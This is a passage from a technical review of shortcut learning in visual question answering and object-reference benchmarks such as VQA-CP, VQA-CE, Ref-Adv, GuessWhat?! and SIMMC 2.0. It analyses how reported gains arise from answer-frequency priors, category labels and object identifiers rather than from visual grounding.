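RUBi raised the accuracy of Cadene and colleagues' own model on VQA-CP v2 from 38.46% to 47.11%. Accuracy rose from 42.85% to 68.65% on yes/no questions and from 12.81% to 20.28% on number questions, but barely changed on all other questions, from 43.20% to 43.18%. When the model was retrained on VQA v2, RUBi lowered its accuracy on that dataset from 63.10% to 61.16%.

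So the method did not change average accuracy on the kind of question that Cadene and colleagues used to explain it. It helped most on questions with only two plausible answers, where a model can do well on VQA-CP just by avoiding the answer that was common in training.

### Scoring well by reversing the training frequencies

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, gave an extreme example of this trick. Their program ignores the image and reads only the opening words of the question. It counts how often each answer occurred in training for that question type, then picks an answer at random with probability inversely proportional to its count, so the rarer an answer was in training, the more often the program gives it.

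This program scored 83.25% on the yes/no questions of VQA-CP v2 and 49.30% on the number questions, well above RUBi's 68.65% and 20.28%. It scored almost zero on the remaining questions, which have too many possible answers for guessing to work. The program works because answer frequencies in the test are roughly the reverse of those in training, and anyone who knows how Agrawal and colleagues divided the data can exploit this.

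Teney and colleagues also tested UpDn, a standard model that applies attention to detected objects, by replacing its first choice of answer with its second for every question. This raised its accuracy on yes/no questions from 42.98% to 82.44%. On 8,000 questions held out from the training data, where the frequencies were not reversed, the same change lowered yes/no accuracy from 79.45% to 44.12%.

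They argue that published methods also benefit from the reversal, sometimes without their designers intending it. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers used the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, which favours the settings that best match the reversed frequencies. Researchers then checked performance under normal frequencies by retraining on VQA v2, where answers are more evenly balanced and the side effects are smaller.

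To demonstrate this, Teney and colleagues added a penalty when training UpDn. They paired each question with a random image and penalised the model for giving the correct answer a high probability, since nothing in that image supported it. With the setting that did best on the test, overall accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose from 38.82% to 55.37%, while accuracy on the held-out training questions fell from 64.73% to 54.24%. A copy retrained on VQA v2 lost less than three points, so the usual check of retraining on VQA v2 would have missed most of that drop.

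*Overcoming Language Priors with Self-supervised Learning for Visual Question Answering* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2020) proposed nearly the same penalty as a remedy for language priors and reported 57.59% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 49.50% for the best earlier method. The idea is sensible, because a model shouldn't be confident of an answer when the image is irrelevant. With a weaker setting of the penalty, Teney and colleagues did find a gain of about two points on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number, but performance on the held-out questions fell by a similar amount. They recommend concentrating on questions with these other answers and testing the same trained copy of a model under both normal and reversed frequencies.

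In *MUTANT*, Gokhale and colleagues edited training images and questions so that the answers changed, for instance by removing a person from a photograph or adding "not" to a question. Adding these edited examples to the training data raised LXMERT's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 46.23% to 69.52%. The gain was about 50 points on yes/no questions, but only 2.3 points on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number. Editing a yes/no question usually produces the opposite answer, so the added examples also make the rare training answers more common. The gain may therefore come partly from better use of the image and partly from better-balanced answers.

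### Directing models to the right part of the image

A second group of methods tries to improve grounding directly. HINT and SCR use information from people about which image regions matter for a question, and train the model to rely most on those regions when answering. Both raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by eight to ten points, which looked like evidence that better grounding reduces reliance on priors.

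Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this explanation by giving the methods wrong importance scores. In one condition they reversed the scores, so that training directed the model to the regions people had considered irrelevant. In another they assigned random scores, and in a third they drew new random scores for every pass through the data.

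| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Regions people considered relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Regions people considered irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random regions, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 |

UpDn without either method scored 40.1%, so the methods added eight or nine points whichever regions the researchers chose. The different versions were right or wrong together on about 90% of the test questions. The versions trained with correct information relied on relevant regions more often than the others did, but they were no more accurate. Even in these versions, the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant ones in only 29.76% of cases for HINT and 19.78% for SCR.

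Shrestha and colleagues suspected that the methods worked by making the model fit its training data less closely, so that it relied less on the training answer frequencies. HINT and SCR had lowered training accuracy from 84.0% to 73.9% and 75.9%, respectively. To test this, they added a penalty that pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero and uses no information about regions. Applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the penalty raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

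These results show that the reported gains of HINT and SCR didn't depend on better grounding, but they leave open whether grounding could help under other conditions. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that the image features a model receives often don't contain the relevant object. Directing a model to a region can't help if the information is missing there. When they corrected this in training and testing, grounding methods became much more effective.

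### Shortcuts that use the image

The tests so far target rules that predict the answer from the question alone, but a model can also use a shortcut that involves the image. If the question contains "what" and "sport" and there is a racket in the picture, "tennis" is nearly always right. A blind baseline cannot use this rule, and a model that uses it will lose accuracy when researchers remove the image, so it will look well grounded.

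Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched the VQA v2 training data for such rules:

1. An object detector labelled the objects in every image.
2. The researchers reduced each training example to a list of the words in the question, the detected objects and the answer. They ignored word order and the positions of the objects.
3. A program found combinations that occurred in at least about eight examples. Each combination that included an answer became a rule, such as "what" + "sport" + racket → "tennis".
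4. The researchers calculated each rule's confidence, which is the share of matching training examples for which it gives the right answer, and dropped rules below 30%. If two rules had the same conditions but different answers, they kept the more confident one. They also removed a longer rule if a shorter one gave the same answer with higher confidence.

This left about 1.12 million rules, and about 90% of them combined words with objects. The tennis rule matched 667 training examples and was right for 98.05% of them. On the validation set, it matched 291 examples and was right for 98.97%. It fails on the question "What sport field is in the background?", asked about a photograph of a racket in front of a soccer field.

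Dancette and colleagues then collected the 63,298 validation questions for which every matching rule gives the wrong answer. They call this test VQA-CounterExamples, or VQA-CE. Unlike VQA-CP, it works on models already trained on VQA v2. UpDn scored 63.52% on the full validation set but 33.91% on the counterexamples. ViLBERT, which was pre-trained on a large collection of captioned images, scored 67.77% on the full set and 39.24% on the counterexamples.

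The size of these falls is hard to interpret because the counterexamples include fewer yes/no questions and are unusual by construction, so a model that used no shortcuts would probably find them harder too. A more informative test is whether a model's wrong answers are the ones a rule predicts. One rule gives "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the image contains a skateboard. It matched 31 validation questions and was wrong for four of them. UpDn and ViLBERT gave the rule's answer on all 31, including those four, while the question-only model never gave it. This is good evidence for a shortcut that uses the image, but Dancette and colleagues picked the rules with the highest agreement from a very large set, so such examples can't show how common the behaviour is.

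*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng et al., 2022) extended the idea to nine test sets in the VQA-VS benchmark. Each set contains questions whose answers are rare given a different cue, such as the question's opening words, a keyword, an object in the image or a combination of these. The training data keeps its natural answer frequencies. UpDn scored 65.20% on ordinary test questions and averaged 46.80% over the nine sets. LXMERT scored 72.21% and 53.70%, and did better than UpDn on every set, with or without debiasing. Better vision would explain this, although LXMERT's pre-training also improved its language processing.

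Together, these benchmarks show whether gains on VQA-CP v2 carry over to other tests. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding a debiasing method to a model. The LMH method combines the model's predictions with the training set's answer frequencies for each question type during training, then drops the frequencies at test time.

| Method | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-CE counterexamples | GQA-OOD rare answers | VQA-VS average |
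|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi | +4.5 | −1.7 | −6.4 | −3.9 |
| LMH | +12.3 | +0.4 | −9.9 | −1.0 |
| Random images, Teney and colleagues | +15.6 | +0.5 | – | – |
| Random images, Zhu and colleagues | +16.0 | – | – | −1.2 |

The base model is UpDn, except for RUBi on VQA-VS, where Si and colleagues used a different one. The GQA-OOD figure for LMH comes from a version without one of its penalties. Despite these differences, gains of up to 16 points on VQA-CP v2 consistently shrink to half a point or turn into losses on tests that don't reverse the training frequencies.

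Si and colleagues also measured the effect of using the test set to choose settings. On VQA-VS, Zhu and colleagues' model scored 0.24 points higher than UpDn when they selected it with the shifted test questions, but 1.18 points lower when they selected it with ordinary validation questions.

### Language priors in large models

Researchers can't easily repeat the VQA-CP experiment on the large vision-language models of 2025 and 2026. It requires control over the training data, and these models are trained on huge collections that may include the test questions and answers. Dancette and colleagues left ViLBERT out of their VQA-CP results because its pre-training used balanced data. The falls of 23 to 32 points are therefore weak evidence about today's models. More recent tests change the question or compare a model's answers with and without the image.

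*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) compares four differently worded versions of each question about the same 540 images. The hardest version comes directly from the image, and its wording gives away as little as possible. All eleven models did worse on this version, and the open-weight models, whose parameters are publicly available, dropped the most. This suggests that large models still benefit from cues in the wording. A question that gives less away may also be harder to answer from the image, which could again explain part of the drop. The study checked for this with difficulty ratings from a language model and new human annotations, and concluded that the questions do depend on the image. It also found that training can reduce the reliance on wording.

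*Seeing is Believing* (2026) measures each model against its own prior, which avoids the need to control the training data. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without the image and then answers it again with the image. The "prior adherence rate" counts only the questions that the model got wrong without the image:

prior adherence rate = questions where the model repeats its wrong answer / questions it got wrong without the image

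Suppose a model gets 60 questions wrong without the image and repeats the same wrong answer on 15 of them when it has the image, a rate of 25%. If each question has four options, random guessing on the second attempt would also repeat the first answer about 25% of the time. A rate well above that would show that the prior still influences the answer, but, as with the bananas, a model may keep to its prior because it can't make out the relevant detail in the image.

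## Finding the right object from its category

When a model has to find an object in a picture, the most useful shortcut is usually the object's category. If someone says "the dog next to the ball" and the picture contains one dog, the model can ignore everything after "dog". If it contains two dogs, the category narrows the choice to those two, and the model needs the rest of the phrase to pick one. Unless annotators supply the category labels, this shortcut requires the picture, so a blind baseline would miss it, as it would miss the racket rule from VQA-CounterExamples.

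### How far the noun goes

Cirik and colleagues studied single phrases in Google-Ref, a dataset of about 26,000 photographs with 104,000 annotations. CMN, the better of the two systems tested, divides a phrase into a subject, a relation and a second object. Despite this design, which should make it depend on grammar, it lost only three points with shuffled words and less than two when retrained on just the nouns and adjectives. It scored 64.2% with nouns alone.

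They also trained CMN without any phrase. It still chose the right box 41.1% of the time, compared with 20.4% for random guessing.

The picture alone can reveal part of the answer. In Google-Ref, an object could be a target only if the photograph contained two to four objects of the same type, because the word "dog" would be enough to find the only dog in a picture. In a photograph of two dogs and a ball, the ball is therefore never the target. A program that has learned to ignore objects that are the only one of their type will be right half the time on that photograph without reading the description, instead of a third of the time. Some categories rarely appear in groups, and 43 of the 90 categories were targets less than 1% of the times they occurred.

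Cirik and colleagues then built two small networks, which they call sieves, to test how well such cues identify the target. Sieve I scores each box by its appearance and position, without using the phrase, to filter out unlikely targets. Sieve II uses the phrase to predict whether the object in each remaining box belongs to the target's category. It is not trained to tell apart two objects of the same category. The table shows how often, in per cent, the right box was among a model's first one, two or three choices.

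| Model | First choice | First two | First three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.4 | 40.3 | 55.7 |
| Sieve I | 40.1 | 71.2 | 86.6 |
| Both sieves | 48.8 | 84.2 | 95.3 |
| CMN | 70.5 | 92.6 | 97.9 |

The 84.2% looks as if category were nearly enough to solve the task, but the annotation rule makes a high figure likely. Suppose k objects share the target's category and a model picks among them at random. Its chance of finding the target within m guesses is

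m / k, for m up to k

If an image contains two dogs, a model that knows only that the target is a dog has a 50% chance of picking the right one on its first guess and a 100% chance within two guesses. With three dogs the chances are 33% and 67%, and with four they are 25% and 50%. Images in Google-Ref contain at least two objects of the target's category, so a model that knows only the category can expect at most 50% accuracy on its first guess. The sieves' 48.8% is just below that.

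CMN beats the sieves by 22 points on the first guess, but by only 8 when both have two guesses. The rest of the phrase matters most for choosing between objects of the same category, and a second guess often makes that choice unnecessary. The sieves combine vision and language to some extent, since they recognise the category from the pixels, but they don't use the attributes and relations that distinguish one dog from another.

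### When word order changes the target

Shuffling may have little effect because of the phrases rather than the models. Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020), in *Words aren't enough, their order matters*, gave people shuffled phrases from the same dataset, which they call RefCOCOg. Five workers tried each test item, and for 83.7% of the items at least three of them found the right object. For example, "a blue snowboard" identifies the same thing in any order. But people can also put jumbled words back in order when only one order makes sense, so word order may be informative in more than the remaining 16.3% of items.

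Akula and colleagues put the items that people solved in a set called Ref-Easy and the other 1,568 in Ref-Hard. Workers then rewrote the Ref-Hard phrases to describe a different object while keeping most of the content words. For example, "The blue bike behind the red car" became "The red car behind the blue bike". The new target was the object that people had most often confused with the original when the words were shuffled. These 3,704 rewritten phrases form a third test, Ref-Adv. In the bike and car example, looking for the categories in the phrase does not identify the target, because both versions mention a bike and a car.

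| | Ref-Easy | Ref-Hard | Ref-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroundNet | 67.1 | 54.5 | 42.9 |
| CMN | 69.6 | 68.6 | 49.5 |
| MattNet | 81.0 | 65.9 | 54.6 |
| ViLBERT | 85.9 | 72.0 | 70.9 |
| People (100 phrases each) | 98 | 95 | 96 |

Akula and colleagues conclude that existing methods fail to exploit linguistic structure. The table supports this more strongly for some models than for others. A model that ignores word order should choose the same object for both versions of the bike phrase, so it can be right only once. Its scores on Ref-Hard and Ref-Adv should add up to no more than about 100%. GroundNet's scores add up to 97%, so it may have ignored word order altogether. The sum is about 120% for CMN and MattNet, and 143% for ViLBERT. The limit is only approximate, because workers changed some words as well as their order and often wrote several versions of a phrase. Even so, ViLBERT's sum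 is hard to explain unless it used word order in many of the pairs.

ViLBERT scored 14 points lower on Ref-Hard than on Ref-Easy, but only slightly lower on Ref-Adv than on Ref-Hard. Training it jointly on questions about spatial relations raised its Ref-Adv score to 73.9%.

### What the GuessWhat?! oracle needs to know

In GuessWhat?!, the questioner usually learns the target object's category over several turns. The dataset of de Vries and colleagues contains 155,280 games about photographs with three to twenty objects, with an average of 5.2 questions per game. The questioner sees the list of objects only when it is time to guess.

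The oracle model, which answers the questions, can receive up to five inputs. These are the current question, the target's category label, its position, a close-up of it and the whole image. The position consists of eight numbers: the left, top, right and bottom edges of the target's box, the two coordinates of its centre, and its width and height. Horizontal and vertical coordinates run from −1 to 1, with zero at the centre of the picture. If the standing dog's box runs from 0.2 to 0.6 horizontally and from −0.5 to 0.3 vertically, its position is

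[0.2, −0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.4, −0.1, 0.4, 0.8]

The oracle can determine from these numbers, without any pixels, that the dog is right of centre. It can't determine whether the dog is left of the ball, because its input doesn't include the ball's position.

De Vries and colleagues trained a separate oracle for each combination of inputs. These are some of the test errors:

| Input | Error (%) |
|---|---|
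| None (always "no") | 50.9 |
| Question | 41.2 |
| Question and whole image | 39.8 |
| Question and position | 31.3 |
| Question and close-up | 29.2 |
| Question and category | 25.7 |
| Question, position and close-up | 26.2 |
| Question, category and position | 21.5 |
| Question, category, position and close-up | 22.1 |

(The text of the paper swaps the figures for category and close-up, but its discussion agrees with the table.)

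The best oracle uses no pixels. Adding the close-up raised its error on new games from 21.5% to 22.1% but lowered its error on the training games from 17.2% to 16.1%, which suggests that the network learned details of the training games that didn't carry over. The close-up may still hold further information. When the label was absent, adding the close-up to the question and position cut the error from 31.3% to 26.2%.

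### How the guesser chooses

The guesser uses one network to turn the finished dialogue into a list of numbers, h. Another network turns each object's category and eight position numbers into a list of the same length, r. The guesser then gives object j the probability

p(j) = exp(h · r_j) / Σ exp(h · r_i)

where h · r_j is large when the dialogue fits the object, and the sum runs over all the objects in the picture. The two dogs on the lawn have the same category, so their r values differ only because their boxes do. The guesser has no direct information about which dog is asleep, although a sleeping dog's box is probably wider and flatter.

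This guesser chose wrongly in 38.7% of games, compared with 82.9% for random guessing and 9.2% for people. Adding features of the whole image raised the error slightly, to 39.5%. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the features were too coarse and that the questions and object data already contained most of the visual information. Another possible reason is that the features described the whole photograph rather than individual objects, so they were poorly suited to showing which dog was standing.

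In *"Yes" and "No"*, Greco, Testoni and Bernardi compared image encoders on games that people had won. Accuracy was 64.7% without the image and 64.5% with features from a standard image network. It rose to 69.2% with a pre-trained LXMERT encoder, but was 64.4% when LXMERT was trained from scratch. All these guessers also received each object's category and position. Since pre-training also improves how LXMERT processes language, better vision may explain only part of the gain.

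The final question often contains enough information for a good guess. In games that ended with a "yes", the LXMERT guesser scored 71.9% with the full dialogue and 61.2% with only the last question and answer. Without the last turn, it scored 49.9%. People tend to finish by describing the object they have in mind, such as "Is it the scissor on the left of the picture?" These descriptions are much like the single phrases in Google-Ref.

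Neither de Vries and colleagues nor Greco and colleagues tested a guesser that had the categories but not the positions, so their results don't separate the two cues. In *On the role of effective and referring questions in GuessWhat?!*, Mazuecos, Testoni and colleagues (2020) analyse a game where the difference matters. The picture contains seven cows and a wooden stick. After a "yes" to "is it a cow?", a guesser with only the categories would have a one-in-seven chance of picking the target. The player then learned that the target was not the big cow in the middle and not on the left, but in the front. These answers, almost entirely about position, left only one cow.

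### Which questions the label answers

How much the label helps the oracle depends on what people ask. Shekhar, Venkatesh and colleagues (2019) sorted the questions by keyword in *Beyond Task Success*. About 38% of the human questions were about category, including broad ones such as "is it a vehicle?". Another 40% mentioned location and 15.5% mentioned colour. A question such as "Is it the white one on the left?" counted under both.

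*They Are Not All Alike* (Testoni, Greco and colleagues, 2020) measured the oracle's accuracy on each kind of question, using games that people had won. It compared the usual oracle, which has the object's label and position but no image, with two that had the image but no label. One used ResNet, a standard image network, and the other used LXMERT.

| Question about | Label, no image | ResNet, no label | LXMERT, no label |
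|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 93.4 | 83.2 | 91.1 |
| Location | 67.3 | 66.4 | 77.0 |
| Colour | 61.6 | 68.1 | 76.4 |
| Action | 64.3 | 65.4 | 77.2 |
| All questions | 75.9 | 72.7 | 82.2 |

The usual oracle is much more accurate on category questions than on the rest. If 38% of the questions are about category, and it answers those with 93% accuracy and the others with about 65%, its overall accuracy comes to roughly 76%, close to the actual figure. Its overall score therefore depends heavily on the proportion of category questions people ask.

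The oracle's accuracy on location questions is low even though it has the target's position. It scored 76.4% on questions like "Is it the one on the left?", 67.1% on those that relate the target to another object, such as "Is it the pen behind the PC?", and 63.3% on those about groups or order. LXMERT scored 83.4%, 77.2% and 71.6% on these three kinds, respectively.

### Whether using the label is a shortcut

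In de Vries and colleagues' experiments on GuessWhat?!, the oracle given an object's category label beat the oracle given a close-up of the object. This shows little about how much vision the questions require, because the labels came from annotators who had looked at the photographs and recognised the objects. The comparison is therefore between human recognition and that of an older image network.

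LXMERT's results support this. It had to recognise the target from image features, but came within 2.3 points of the labelled oracle on category questions and beat it by 6.3 points overall. Visual information was therefore useful for this task, at least to a model that could extract it. LXMERT had learned from labels, since one of its pre-training tasks was to predict the labels of detected objects, but it did not receive the target's label during the game.

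Supplying labels is still reasonable in an experiment on dialogue rather than vision, because it separates recognition errors from errors in following the conversation. In a robot or a phone app, however, a detector would have to supply the labels, and it would sometimes be wrong. Testoni and colleagues call the oracle's use of the correct label "unpleasant", and their own table suggests that removing it gives a better test.

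The labels and positions can also affect how a model learns to play. Shekhar and colleagues studied a questioner that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for winning. It asked about location in 74.8% of its questions and won 56.3% of its games, but it repeated a question word for word in 96.5% of games. In one losing game it asked "is it in top?" four times in a row. Shekhar and colleagues suggest that it relied on location because the oracle and guesser receive positions and categories directly.

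### Objects without a known category

In *CompGuessWhat?!*, Suglia, Konstas and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when the category label doesn't help, using games whose target belonged to a category absent from the training data, such as a crocodile. One set of games used pictures with at least one object from a familiar category, and another used pictures with none. A questioner, an oracle and a guesser, all trained on the original data, played these games.

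They also trained a simple classifier to check whether the model's internal summary of a dialogue contained the target's attributes. The classifier used the summary to predict facts such as what a microwave is used for and what colour this particular one is. The last column of the table gives the classifier's F1 score, and the other columns give the percentage of games won.

| Model | Ordinary games | New target, some familiar objects | New target, no familiar objects | Attributes (F1) |
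|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.8 | 16.9 | 18.6 | 7.8 |
| DeVries-SL | 41.5 | 31.3 | 28.4 | 48.5 |
| DeVries-RL | 53.5 | 43.9 | 38.7 | 47.2 |
| GDSE-SL | 49.1 | 29.8 | 22.3 | 60.1 |
| GDSE-CL | 59.8 | 43.4 | 29.8 | 59.8 |

DeVries-SL learned to ask questions from human dialogues, and DeVries-RL had further training that rewarded it for winning. The GDSE models come from Shekhar and colleagues and use one shared summary for asking and guessing. GDSE-CL also trained on games it played itself. (The abstract of *CompGuessWhat?!* gives 50.06% as the best accuracy on new categories, but that figure is GDSE-CL's average over all the tests.)

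GDSE-CL won more ordinary games than the other models, but its success rate halved when the picture contained no familiar objects. Suglia and colleagues attribute the drop to how these models represent objects. The models learn a list of numbers for each category in training, so they have none for an unfamiliar category such as crocodiles. Neither the oracle nor the guesser receives a picture of the object to use instead. The drop therefore shows how much the whole system depended on known labels, but not whether a model with access to the pixels would have recognised a crocodile's features.

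DeVries-RL lost less accuracy and scored highest on pictures containing only unfamiliar object categories. About 70% of the DeVries models' questions were about location, compared with 20% for GDSE, and an object's position is available even when its category is unknown. DeVries-RL may therefore have done best on new categories by relying on position, the other cue it was given.

Extra training raised the success rate by more than ten points in both families without improving the attribute scores, so a higher success rate didn't mean that the dialogue summary contained more about the object. But some of the attributes tested, such as what a microwave is used for, are the same for every object in the category, so a summary that recorded only "microwave" would get credit for them. GDSE-CL's text encoder scored 57.3 without the image, close to the full model's 59.8.

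### Harder tests for current models

Large vision-language models now score about 90% on RefCOCO and RefCOCOg, the standard benchmarks for single phrases. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ref-Adv*, argue that these scores overstate what the models can do, because the phrases are often short and the pictures contain few objects of the target's category. Their benchmark has the same name as the test by Akula and colleagues but is a new dataset of 5,000 items. They built most of it as follows:

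1. They selected photographs with at least three objects of the same category.
2. GPT-4o picked out the two most similar ones. It listed what separates this pair from the other objects, and what separates the two from each other.
3. GPT-4o combined just enough of these features into a phrase, sometimes using a negation.
4. Three people checked each phrase, and the researchers kept it only if all three found it correct and unambiguous and agreed that the picture contained a near match. Only 18.7% of the phrases passed.

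In a picture with one sleeping dog and two standing ones, such a phrase would be "the standing dog that isn't wearing a collar". The word "dog" fits all three animals, and adding "standing" still leaves two.

Models in this test draw their own box, which counts as correct if its overlap with the right box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model from 2025, with the original phrases and with three altered versions.

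| Phrase | RefCOCO | RefCOCOg | Ref-Adv (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.7 | 89.9 | 58.3 |
| Words in random order | 82.8 | 75.3 | 41.5 |
| One descriptor deleted | 88.0 | 85.3 | 51.9 |
| Replaced by "the one" | 35.1 | 38.3 | 21.4 |

Unlike Cirik and colleagues, Dong and colleagues did not retrain the model on the altered phrases, so the 14.6-point drop on RefCOCOg shows that this model uses word order when it is available. The model scored 75.3% on shuffled phrases, below the 83.7% people scored, although the people could choose from boxes already drawn.

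When "the one" replaced the phrase, the model still found the target in more than a third of the RefCOCO and RefCOCOg pictures. CMN scored a similar 41.1% without a phrase. Dong and colleagues suggest that models can pick up regularities when their training data comes from the same source as the benchmark. Many RefCOCO pictures also have fewer similar objects, which probably contributes.

The result with one descriptor deleted is less favourable to the new benchmark than Dong and colleagues suggest. If every descriptor in a phrase were necessary, at least two objects would fit the shortened phrase, and even a perfect model would be right only about half the time. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is far from perfect on this test but still scored 51.9%, so many of the deleted descriptors must have been unnecessary, either for identifying the object or for the way this model finds it.

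On the full benchmark, the best scores were 63.7% for GPT-4o, 59.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 59.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with step-by-step reasoning. For GPT-4o, a separate program had also marked and numbered the objects in the picture. On a public subset of 1,142 items, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 54.0% and the largest Qwen3.5 model, from 2026, scored 68.0%. The Qwen3.5 model's accuracy was 70.1% when there were two or three other objects of the target's category, but 56.6% when there were seven or more.

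Dong and colleagues observed that models often chose the near match. A model that always narrowed the choice to the two most similar objects and then guessed would score 50%. The 54.0% score could come mostly from such partial matching, but the 68.0% score requires telling the last two objects apart in a fair number of cases. *FORUM* (2026) uses the benchmark to study whether models from different developers can correct one another's choices, on the theory that they are often misled by different distractors.

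Scores vary much more on *RefBench-PRO* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested 24 models on 6,000 phrases divided equally among six tasks. In one task, the model must find an object that differs from others of its category in some attribute. In another, the phrase describes an object without naming it. On average across the five tasks in which the target is present, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 71.4%, GPT-5 26.1%, GPT-4o 12.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9.6%.

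The low scores on RefBench-PRO probably come more from trouble producing accurate coordinates than from trouble finding the object. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably understands more of the phrases than its low score suggests, because it scored 59.1% on the 2026 Ref-Adv, where Dong and colleagues adapted the instructions to each model's way of giving coordinates. GPT-4o did well on Ref-Adv when it could name a numbered object instead of drawing a box.

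The sixth task describes an object that isn't in the picture, and the correct response is to reject the phrase. Qwen3-VL-8B did so in only 15.8% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 3.1%. In Google-Ref and GuessWhat?!, there is always a target, so a model loses no points for always picking the closest match.

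## Object references in shopping and household dialogues

In the shopping dialogues of SIMMC 2.0, every object has a number and a link to a catalogue, and the model's input also identifies the objects the assistant has already mentioned. Each of these cues can help a model find the object a customer means without using the image.

### What a SIMMC 2.0 model receives

Huang, Wang and Tam (2021), in *UNITER-Based Situated Coreference Resolution with Rich Multimodal Input*, list what a model may use when a customer asks a question such as "How much is the red jacket on the left?" The model gets the dialogue so far, the image, a numbered box around each object, and the numbers of the objects the assistant mentioned earlier. It can also look up each object's brand, price, sizes and customer rating in the catalogue. It is not allowed to look up colour, type, pattern or sleeve length, so it should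 need the image to identify the red jackets.

Kottur and colleagues built all the shops from a small catalogue of about 290 fashion items and 110 pieces of furniture, which a program rearranged within eight hand-made scenes. Because the same jacket appears in many shops, a model can learn what it looks like from how customers describe it.

### Object numbers and recent mentions

Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Multi-Modal Representations for Ambiguity Detection & Coreference Resolution*, examined these cues using a model based on LXMERT. An image network first predicts each object's colour and type and generates a short description, such as "blue trousers display". For each object, the model then takes as input the assistant's last turn, the ID numbers of the objects mentioned in it, the customer's words, the object's own ID number and description, and features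 of the image region inside the object's box. It estimates the probability that the customer means that object, and returns every object above a threshold.

The researchers retrained the model with one input blanked out at a time. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

| Change | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 60.83 |
| No customer's words | 33.72 |
| No list of objects just mentioned | 48.93 |
| No object numbers in the descriptions | 48.98 |
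| No descriptions | 54.50 |
| No image-region features | 57.44 |
| No box coordinates | 60.83 |
| Correct colours and types in the descriptions | 70.71 |

Of the target objects, 52.5% have a number below 10 and 30.1% have a number below 5. Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues suggest that models can learn to favour low numbers, but these numbers could be common because some scenes are small. Furniture scenes have about 10 objects and account for 36% of the dialogues, while fashion scenes have about 30. If numbering always started at zero and every object were equally likely to be the target, about 57% of targets would have a number below 10 and 29% a number below 5. The actual numbering is less regular, but these estimates are close to the real figures. Picking a random number below 5 scores only 4.69, so low numbers alone are not much help.

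The numbers seem to matter more for keeping track of the conversation. Removing them from the descriptions lowered F1 by almost exactly as much as removing the list of objects just mentioned. The model needs the number in both the list and the object's description to recognise that object 56 has just come up, so removing either one prevents the match. Using the number to match an object to an earlier mention is not a shortcut, unlike guessing from the number 56 that the object is a jacket.

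Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues also report results for the official baseline, a small language model. They describe it as generating object numbers from the dialogue and the earlier mentions, without knowing which objects are in the scene. Its F1 was 36.37 with the numbers of earlier mentions and 15.23 without them, a result labelled "no Object IDs".

Even 15.23 is well above the score for random low numbers. Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues think the baseline has learned some connection between numbers and objects. Repeated scenes may explain this, because the dataset has only 1,566 different views for 11,244 dialogues. Kottur and colleagues split it at random, so many test views probably also occur in training. The model could then learn which number "the brown table" usually has.

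A program that repeats the objects in the assistant's last turn scores 33.16, close to the full baseline. It is often right because customers tend to reply to a recommendation with something like "I like it, add it to my cart." Repeating the last mention is a sensible way to interpret "it", since a real assistant would know what it had just recommended and Kottur and colleagues meant some references to depend on the dialogue alone. But this method fails on "the red one next to it", and the overall F1 doesn't separate the two cases.

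Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues' model scored 33.72 without the customer's words, about the same as this program. The model may have done little more than repeat the last mention. Huang and colleagues raised their model's score from 67.4 to 72.8 by adding a marker for objects the assistant had mentioned before.

### Catalogue identifiers in place of vision

Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues replaced object numbers, which change from scene to scene, with one fixed token per catalogue item, such as "OBJECT_320" for a particular lamp. If customers call this item "the white lamp" in training, the model can learn to connect the token with those words and recognise the lamp in a new scene without visual information about it. The change raised F1 from 60.83 to 68.53, and removing the descriptions as well raised it to 70.29.

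That is almost the same as the 70.71 the model scored with scene numbers and correct colours and types. The identifier therefore seems about as useful to the model as the visual metadata that the rules forbid. The rules allow the identifier because it belongs to the scene data.

Permitted metadata may have a similar effect. Adding catalogue text to Huang and colleagues' model raised its F1 from 58.2 to 67.4, although the text gave no colours or types. Customers sometimes ask for a brand, but brand, price, sizes and rating together may also identify the item, since few items in a catalogue of 400 are likely to share all four.

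*SimpleMTOD* (Hemanthage, Dondrup and colleagues, 2023) removed the image. Its language model reads the dialogue and a list of catalogue tokens, each paired with one of nine image regions, such as top left. The model scored 73.5, while an earlier version without the list of objects and regions scored 67.6. *GRAVL-BERT*, a system that also uses the objects' appearance, their spatial relations and the background, scored 78.3 in the official challenge.

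Visual information was useful, but the model could get much of it without image-region features. In Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues' table, removing those features lowered the score by 3.4 points, while removing the customer's words lowered it by 27.1. But the model without region features still had descriptions produced from the image, and no version lacked both the features and the descriptions. The image network got only 65.4% of colours and types right on average, and correcting them raised the score by almost 10 points.

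The image should matter most for details that the catalogue lacks, such as whether a shirt is on the wall or on a rack. Given "The purple t-shirt hanging on the wall", Huang and colleagues' model wrongly chose a similar shirt in another place. In *'What are you referring to?'*, Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and colleagues (2023) compared four models on turns where the assistant had to ask which object the customer meant. The models generally had the most trouble interpreting answers that gave a position or a relation to another object.

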